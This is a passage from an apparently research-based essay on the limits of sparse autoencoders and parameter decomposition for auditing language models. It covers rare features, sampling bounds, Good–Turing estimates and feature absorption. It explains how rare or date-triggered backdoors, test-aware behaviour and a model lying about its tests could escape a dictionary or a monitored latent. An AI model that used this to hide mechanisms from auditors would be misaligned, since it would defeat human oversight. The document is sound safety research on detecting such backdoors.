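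On average, the million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B leaves 22 per cent of an activation unexplained. If a dictionary left that share of this activation unexplained, the remainder could hold more than 240 signals as strong as this trigger, all active at once.

In real models, a part of the activations with little of the variance can influence the output more than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method for finding directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later in its answer. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept they tested into a part built from 16 such directions and a remainder. The first part typically contained 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to name a member of a category and replaced this part with the corresponding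 part of another concept. The other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, which contained over 90 per cent of the variance, the other concept appeared there in 5 per cent of trials.

The comparison shows that a component with a small share of the variance can control what a model says. It somewhat favours the small part, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words. It doesn't show that SAEs miss this part, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether SAE reconstructions preserve it. They also report finding no independent replication.

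Large components can also be unimportant. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Training on reconstruction error can therefore use up a dictionary's capacity on variation that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

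A dictionary can have a low error without having found the right features. In a 2026 test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on it. Two popular designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but came close to only three of the directions. A third design recovered nearly all 3,200, but an auditor of a real model has no list of true directions to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

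Even a dictionary with zero reconstruction error may not contain the model's true features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many sparse dictionaries can reconstruct them perfectly. For instance, two latents might point 80 degrees to either side of the true direction. When both are active, their sideways components cancel and the reconstruction is exact, although neither latent is closely aligned with the feature.

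### Running only the understood part

Auditors can't be sure what the unexplained part of a model's activations contains. One answer is to run the model without it, as a reader proposed in reply to Nanda's 2025 essay. The reader hoped that the understood 99.9 per cent of a model would be capable enough to automate research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while people worked on understanding the rest.

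Another commenter accepted the logic but thought the figure was far out of reach. As far as they knew, the best explanations accounted for only about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain. Nanda thought a stricter definition of understanding might at least deal with his own objection that the labels leave out information.

In the GPT-4 experiment, replacing one layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with a tenth of the computation. Replacing every layer's activations would presumably reduce performance further, since errors in early layers would affect the later ones. The reconstruction also used any of the 16 million latents that became active, whether or not anyone could say what they meant. Restricting it to latents that people had correctly interpreted would leave out still more of the activations.

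A loss of capability might be acceptable in a trusted overseer, but deleting the remainder can also remove something that makes a model safe. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Connor Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on web-style text failed to capture the features a chat model uses to refuse requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. A developer who ran the model through an SAE trained on web-style text might remove a hidden backdoor but also weaken the model's refusals, so the resulting model would need its own safety tests.

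### Splitting the weights into parts

Another response is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Activations depend on the input, so a dictionary can learn only from the text that researchers use. The weights are fixed and finite, and they contain every mechanism the model has, including any backdoor whose trigger has never appeared. If an auditor could split the weights into understandable parts that add up to the whole, those parts would seem to include every mechanism.

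In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for parts that sum to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. Braun and colleagues had not yet scaled it beyond toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a more practical successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses smaller parts and trains a second network to predict which ones each input needs.

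Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a simple part that reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Δ is whatever the parts do not reproduce. Like an error node, it is defined as the difference, so the sum is always exact. Training encourages Δ to be small and always treats it as unnecessary to the model.

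The parts of a decomposition can add up to the right total and still be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate part for every passage in the training data, each built to produce the right output for that passage alone, plus one more part to make the total correct. It would amount to a lookup table and would explain nothing about how the model works. To rule this out, they require that the model's output on a given input stay the same when any combination of the parts not needed for that input is switched off, fully or partly. They can't test every combination, so they test random ones and search for those that change the output most.

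The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and each token needed 205 of them on average. The table shows how well the model worked without Δ. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it performed equally well.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
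| Only the parts with any importance for the token | 2.94 | 12% |

The second row comes closest to the proposal of running only the understood part. Without Δ, the model keeps nearly all its performance. This is a far better result than for the SAE in GPT-4, although the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ so much in size. But an auditor would have to understand all the parts and how they interact. The fourth row is more relevant to explaining individual outputs, and it shows a large loss of performance.

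The deliberate search for damaging combinations caused bigger problems. It could alter only parts, or fractions of parts, that the decomposition had classed as unnecessary for the input. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, they had changed by 40 and no longer resembled the originals.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every such attack. Parts not in use still interfere slightly with each other, and a thorough search can combine many small disturbances into a large one that would never arise in normal use. They acknowledge they don't know how much robustness is enough. The answer matters for an audit because explanations of single inputs can be combined into an account of the whole model only if the parts left out of each explanation make no difference to it.

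The method also depends on data. Because the sum is exact, a backdoor must be somewhere in the decomposition, but the researchers decide which parts matter by running the model on text. They count a part as alive only if its average importance is above one in a million. A part that was essential on one token in ten million would fall below that threshold, and if the training text never contained the trigger, the backdoor's weights could end up in Δ. Even if Δ is small, it can have a large effect on the right input, for the same reason that a small activation can. The auditor would still have a definite set of matrices to search, which an SAE's reconstruction error does not provide.

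## Why rare features are missed, and how many samples would find them

Dictionaries and weight decompositions depend on the text that researchers run through the model, so they can easily miss a mechanism that the text seldom activates. The best measurement of how rare a mechanism must be to be missed comes from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs in their 34-million-latent dictionary, although the model could name tens of streets in many boroughs.

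### The frequency threshold

To test for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept's name and noted the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This procedure would miss a latent that ranked sixth or lower or had a poor description, so the true figure for the boroughs may be somewhat higher than 60 per cent.

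The researchers then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not.

The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents. In each, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest dictionary, that threshold was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

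If the pattern continues, a dictionary needs about 1/f alive latents to be likely to include a concept with frequency f. To be likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, it would need about a billion alive latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and that the data needed also grows in proportion to the number of features if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in training. An SAE with 80 times the latents, trained on 80 times the data, would need about 6,400 times as much compute.

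They speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with N alive latents contains the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

A concept without its own latent may still be in the reconstruction. For example, a borough might appear as a combination of "London" and "northern suburbs". This would help an auditor who already had the borough in mind, but it would be much less useful to one reading through the latents to find out what the model contained, since neither label mentions the borough.

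The study also could not distinguish between two explanations for the threshold, because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's. The SAEs may have been trained on too few examples of a rare concept to learn it, or Claude may represent rare concepts less distinctly. An auditor could fix the first problem by collecting more examples, but not the second.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn considered how many features might be missing in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model probably contains at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. Olah and Jermyn add that models may have features for memorising particular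 passages, and that these could be numerous and extremely rare. They call the unseen features a kind of dark matter, and write that it may be "effectively impossible" to find features below some frequency without a major advance in method.

The note also describes rare features as less important because they are uncommon. They do matter less to the model's average performance, but an auditor has to care about the worst cases too. A mechanism that fires once in a billion tokens would fire about a thousand times in a trillion tokens of use.

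### Why an SAE learns common features first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the order with a simple model of how an SAE spends a limited number of latents. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles to each other. The average loss is then a sum over features:

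average loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those inputs. The best dictionary of size N divides its latents among the features in the way that minimizes this sum.

In the simplest case, each feature is either on or off. A feature without a latent adds a loss of 1 whenever it is active. With a latent, it is reconstructed perfectly and adds only the sparsity penalty λ. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ, giving it a latent reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, the reduction is 0.0009 for a feature active on one token in a thousand, and 0.0000000009 for a feature active on one in a billion. An optimal SAE therefore uses its N latents for the N most common features, regardless of what those features do.

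This simple case also explains why a smoothly falling loss is poor evidence that a dictionary is nearly complete. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss remaining after N latents is proportional to N^(−α). Training would show steady, predictable progress even if infinitely many features remained undiscovered.

Some features may need more than one latent. If a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, the feature takes up two dimensions, and researchers call the circle a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore keep adding latents to a common manifold instead of using them for rare features.

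To see how bad this could get, suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^(−β). The nth latent on feature i then saves an amount proportional to pᵢ n^(−β−1). In the best allocation, the last latent on each feature saves the same amount, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1, and the shares of successive features shrink so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed proportion of all the latents, however large the dictionary becomes. The first feature gets a number of latents proportional to N, and the list of discovered features ends at the one whose share has fallen to a single latent. If D(N) is the number discovered, then N × D(N)^(−γ) is roughly constant, so

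D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found, D(N), grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N.

A single manifold could take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents for the manifold. By the formula with β = 0.05, one more latent on the manifold would reduce the loss by about 0.05 × 97,000,000^(−1.05), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, in units of the manifold's frequency. A latent for the three-millionth feature would reduce it by about the same amount, because that feature is so rare.

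Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. In their toy experiments, SAEs used thousands of latents on a manifold only when every point on it was the same distance from the centre, as on the surface of a ball. Real features probably vary in strength as well as in direction. When they added this variation, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension and then stopped improving. They also examined public SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B and found few latents that pointed in almost the same direction as another.

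Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the latents of two public SAEs by how often they activate, and found that frequency scaled as rank to the power of about −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They took this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so those slopes seem to imply an α below zero, which would rule out the harmful case. The slopes also cover only latents ranked from about 100 to 10,000, so they are weak evidence about the rarest latents.

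The Claude 3 Sonnet results also fit the more hopeful case. The frequency threshold fell roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents, as expected if the number of concepts grew at the same rate. But not every new latent represented a new concept. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven that were more specialised.

### Training methods for rare features

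An SAE with room for a rare feature may still learn it slowly. Training adjusts a latent's direction only on inputs where the latent is active, so the average adjustment is proportional to the feature's frequency. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that if the most common feature is N times as frequent as the rarest, ordinary gradient descent takes at least N times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest. When N is 10,000 and frequencies follow Zipf's law, Adam, the optimiser used to train many common SAEs, can reduce this ratio to about 100.

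A proposed technique, Fisher preconditioning, divides the feature's frequency out of each adjustment, so that in theory every feature improves at the same rate. The proof holds the codes fixed and assumes that the method's estimates of how often features occur, separately and together, match the data. The full method, BeFOND, also replaces the SAE's encoder with a repeated calculation in which active features suppress others that overlap with them.

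To test such methods, researchers need data whose true features they know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is. The benchmark is easy for SAEs in one respect, because every feature is a direction, as SAEs assume.

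They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, arguing that real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features in the model. They then treat each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best and score it by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design scored about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features scored 0.974. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, assumes that an SAE of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. If so, the other 12,288 features have no latent.

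Vafaii and colleagues gave their dictionaries 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, and measured F1 separately for the rarest quarter of features. BeFOND scored higher than every other design they tested. After 1,000 training updates, it scored 0.28 on rare features, higher than two versions with ordinary gradient steps scored after 100,000. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preconditioning. BeFOND also takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, a standard SAE design.

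The "rare" features in this benchmark are still common by an auditor's standards. The rarest have a base frequency of one sample in 2,000, so a typical training run of 200 million samples contains about 100,000 examples of each. The same run would contain an average of 0.2 examples of a feature that occurs once in a billion samples, and would have an 82 per cent chance of containing none. Preconditioning can make better use of each example, but it can't help with a feature that has no examples in the run.

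The same limit applies to BeFOND's results on a real language model. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND needed about 6 million tokens to match the score of SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at detecting named concepts from a single latent. This is a large gain in efficiency for concepts with plenty of labelled examples, but a sample of 6 million tokens has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

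*C²R* (2026) describes a training penalty that addresses absorption, another way of losing features, in which a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specialised latent covers. Because the penalty works on batches of examples, it might have worked less well for features that appear in few batches. In a test on latents for the 26 letters, rare letters such as Q, J and X did no worse than common ones. This is mildly reassuring, although even Q is far more common than the features at issue in an audit.

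It is also hard to tell when an SAE has had enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Those trained on 25 or 50 million preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the full versions. But in one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched a latent in the full version after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. An auditor who stopped collecting data once reconstruction levelled off would do so long before most latents had stabilised.

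Choosing the data differently might help. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible, which should include more unusual ones. The spread-out samples led to latents with more accurate automated descriptions in 79 per cent of comparisons, but random samples gave better reconstructions. The spread-out method also favoured long activation vectors. A weak signal that triggers a backdoor adds almost nothing to a vector's length, so the method could easily miss it.

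If the auditor knows which subject to look into, a more promising approach is to use text in which the feature is more common. Suppose a feature for one kind of software vulnerability is active once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 100,000 tokens of security reports. If the Claude 3 Sonnet pattern holds, a dictionary trained on the reports would need only about 100,000 alive latents to have an even chance of including it. This is probably one reason why O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs contained specialised features that general ones lacked.

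Building larger dictionaries may make their latents less reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs for image models using pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. Latents in larger dictionaries matched human labels better across a whole collection of pictures, but they tended to respond less reliably when only the labelled property changed. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance. BeFOND's scores on Gemma 2 2B, however, kept rising up to 524,000 latents, so the drawback may depend on the training method or the kind of model.

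### How many tokens an audit would need

Some audits don't need a dictionary to learn a feature, only to catch a mechanism in the act. The auditor runs the model on a large body of text and watches for anything suspicious. If a mechanism fires on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one firing in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a mechanism fires once in a billion tokens, an auditor who samples 100 million tokens would see it fire np = 0.1 times on average, and has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would need about 3 billion tokens.

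The same formula shows what an auditor may conclude after seeing nothing. They can look for the highest rate that would still have given a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no firings in 100 million tokens can say with 95 per cent confidence that the mechanism fires on no more than 3 tokens in 100 million. Over a trillion tokens of use, that rate still allows 30,000 firings.

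| Tokens in the audit | Chance of seeing a once-in-a-billion mechanism | Upper limit on the rate after a clean result | Firings still possible in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,000 |
| 10 billion | More than 99.9% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300 |
| 1 trillion | Practically certain | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 |

To bring the last column down to one, the auditor would have to examine 3 trillion tokens, three times as much text as the model would process in use. Sampling can therefore show that a mechanism is too rare to matter on average, but showing that it will never fire would take a very large sample. The acceptable rate depends on the harm, since 30,000 clumsy sentences in a trillion tokens would hardly matter but 30,000 acts of sabotage would.

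These figures assume that the auditor recognises every firing. An auditor who notices only one in ten has in effect examined only 10 million of the 100 million tokens, and the limit rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The figures also assume that tokens are independent, although tokens from one document share a subject, a language and often a date. An audit of 100 million tokens might consist of 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the mechanism responds to a document's subject, the auditor has made only 100,000 independent observations and, by the rule of three, the mechanism could still fire in up to 3 of every 100,000 documents.

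The usual way of counting dead latents may also misclassify latents for rare features. A latent that had perfectly learned a feature occurring once in a billion tokens would have a 99 per cent chance of never activating in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues checked, and so of being counted as dead. Most of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary were probably useless, since an SAE is unlikely to learn so rare a feature. But an auditor who discards dead latents without further tests would also discard any that had learned one.

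### Estimating what the sample has missed

The rule of three applies to one mechanism that the auditor has in mind. An auditor might also want to know how much they have missed altogether, including mechanisms nobody has thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar problem during the Second World War as part of the work on German Enigma ciphers. Their solution, now called the Good–Turing estimate, uses the items that have turned up exactly once:

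estimated probability of something new = (number of items seen exactly once)/n

This works because any observation in the sample can be treated as if it came after all the others. It would then have been new only if its item appeared nowhere else in the sample. The share of observations whose item appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything the sample does not contain.

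The original Good-Turing estimator assumes that each observation is a single item, but one token can activate many features. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) shows that an estimator of the same form also works in this case. It then estimates how many new features to expect on the next token.

Suppose an auditor logs every mechanism that fires during 100 million tokens and finds 2,000 that fired exactly once. Unlisted mechanisms would then fire at an estimated rate of 2,000/100,000,000, or once every 50,000 tokens. In a trillion tokens of use, they would fire about 20 million times.

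The estimate does not show how many mechanisms are missing or what they do. The model could, for example, have 22,000 mechanisms that each fire once in a billion tokens. About 2,000 of them would then fire once in the audit and about 20,000 would not fire at all, which agrees with the estimate. Together, the 20,000 would fire on one token in 50,000, even though the audit had little chance of finding any one of them.

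An auditor could use this to decide where to search next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the estimate to searching several sources for "interesting" items. The method counts the interesting items that each source has produced exactly once and uses this count to estimate which source is most likely to produce a new one. Someone auditing a coding assistant could compare customer prompts, public code and security reports in this way, counting only mechanisms that looked suspicious. If the security reports produced many suspicious mechanisms once each and the public code produced none, the next million tokens should probably come from security reports.

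The method is much weaker as evidence that one particular mechanism is absent. A mechanism that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 9 per cent chance of firing exactly once in 100 million, so it will usually leave the estimate unchanged. If no mechanism fired exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but some mechanisms could still be missing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a theorem that limits how far the missing mass can exceed its average value when each observation is a single item. With n = 100 million and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 0.00017, or 170 million tokens in a trillion. The real excess will often be much smaller, because the theorem covers every distribution, but an auditor using this theorem alone cannot guarantee a lower limit.

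A more serious problem is that both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future inputs come from the same source as the audit's. If they don't, the auditor has to know how different they are. Suppose no kind of input is more than 1,000 times as common in use as it was in the audit. A mechanism could then fire up to 1,000 times as often, so the upper limit on its rate after 100 million tokens without a firing rises from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. That allows 30 million firings in a trillion tokens.

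No such factor exists for inputs that the audit could never have drawn. Suppose an enormous audit uses only text from before 2026 and finds no mechanism that fired exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would be zero, which might be right for more text of the same age. But the estimate would not cover a mechanism that activates when the date is 2027, even though it could fire on every prompt from the start of that year. The same is true of a secret phrase deliberately planted as a trigger, or of a model that behaves differently whenever its input looks like a test.

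More text from the same source would not solve this problem. An auditor who can guess something about the trigger can look for inputs that contain it, for example by changing the dates in their prompts. An auditor who can't needs a method that works even if the mechanism never fires during the audit. One possibility is to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour from the model's structure.

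## Whether a model has one list of features to complete

Any estimate of how many features an audit has missed assumes that auditors agree on what one feature is. But feature dictionaries often differ. One may have a single entry where another has three, and each may have entries the other lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If a model has no canonical set, "every feature" has no fixed meaning, and an auditor has to decide what the list is for before asking whether it is complete.

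### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter. One SAE had two latents for L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. To find such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent and then on the best two, and counted a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent clearly raised the score for L but barely changed it for N.

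Splitting does little harm to an auditor who reads the whole list, since both L latents are easy to recognise, but it makes coverage figures hard to interpret. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs, so the share of latents an auditor has read does not measure how many concepts they have covered.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Suppose a model represents deceit as a direction p and false reports about software tests as a direction c, at right angles to p. Both have length one. A false test report is always deceitful, so it produces the activation p + c, while other deceit produces p alone. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

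| Dictionary | Code of "deceit" latent on a false test report | Code of "false test report" latent | Sparsity penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| With absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

In the second dictionary, the specific latent points along (p + c)/√2 and alone accounts for the whole activation. The "deceit" latent has encoder weights p − c, which give 1 on other deceit and 0 on a false test report. Training favours this dictionary because its penalty is lower. So does limiting the number of active latents in an SAE, because this dictionary needs one latent instead of two.

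An auditor who watched the "deceit" latent while a coding assistant lied about its tests would see it stay at zero, and might report that the deceit feature was inactive. But the activation still contains p at full strength, so a probe that measured the activation along p would return 1, and later layers can use p as usual. The examples that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal that it misses some cases, because all of them would be real cases of deceit.

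Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy setting with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent, even though it had enough latents for both.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the S direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the latent's S component.

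Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They single out deceptive behaviour as a case where this matters, because an auditor needs confidence that a latent tracks all of it. Absorption is a worse problem for someone who monitors one latent than for someone who reads the whole dictionary, because the dictionary has an entry for the absorbed cases. But the reader still has to recognise that an entry labelled "test results" indicates deception.

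### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

To test whether larger SAEs approach a canonical set of features, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the new latent overlaps with information the smaller SAE already represented.

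Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

The latents of the larger SAEs could also be split into more basic parts. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" to rebuild each latent direction of a 49,152-latent SAE from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. It rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein from parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an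 ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latent directions, so the "Einstein" latent may contain more than these parts. Even though it divides into parts, it may still be the right entry if the model uses it as a unit when answering questions about Einstein. The experiments, on two small models, show that these SAEs did not find canonical units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

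### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, but they would like its contents not to depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

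For Pythia 160M, a small open language model, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of their latents. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 per cent. Bigger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who trained only one SAE could therefore miss meaningful latents by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses.

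### How consistent dictionaries can be

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also pair the latents of two dictionaries, but then average the similarity over all n pairs:

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of the two latents in pair i. A score of 1 means the dictionaries differ at most in the order and scale of their entries. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest codes, scored about 0.80 on Pythia 160M. On artificial data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs with 16 latents and the correct k scored about 0.97.

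An average similarity of 0.80 can include many poor matches. If 60 per cent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but 40 per cent of the latents would fail the 0.7 test. The experiments also used different dictionary sizes and parts of the model, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. They found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse.

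Consistency between runs was lowest for rare latents, where auditors need it most. The 33 most common latents had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, while the 127 rarest had 0.51. Even those rare latents fired at least once in ten million tokens, which is at least 100 times as often as a mechanism that fires once in a billion tokens.

Dictionaries from different runs can disagree even when each is nearly complete. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, it matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the features and used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs. Audits of large models probably resemble this second case, with fewer latents than features.

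Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be the same. It requires perfect reconstruction, at most k active latents, and that no two such sparse codes produce the same activation. It also needs a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. That is about 940,000 examples for 16 latents with three active, and roughly 10²⁹⁴ for 16,384 latents with 50 active. Fewer examples may be enough, since the toy SAEs had only 50,000, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a real audit.

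Two dictionaries might also cover the same regions of activation space with different entries. Ghosh and colleagues describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents which change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small regions of activation space that recur between runs. The SAEs may be dividing those regions differently, in which case an auditor could list regions instead of directions. But "little information" describes an average, which a rare trigger would barely affect.

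### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that models do have one underlying list of features, and that SAEs recover more of it as they grow. The paper assumes that every representation is an exact sum of at most K active features out of M, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for a sparse sum to reveal which features produced it. This is a version of the strong linear hypothesis that Smith disputes.

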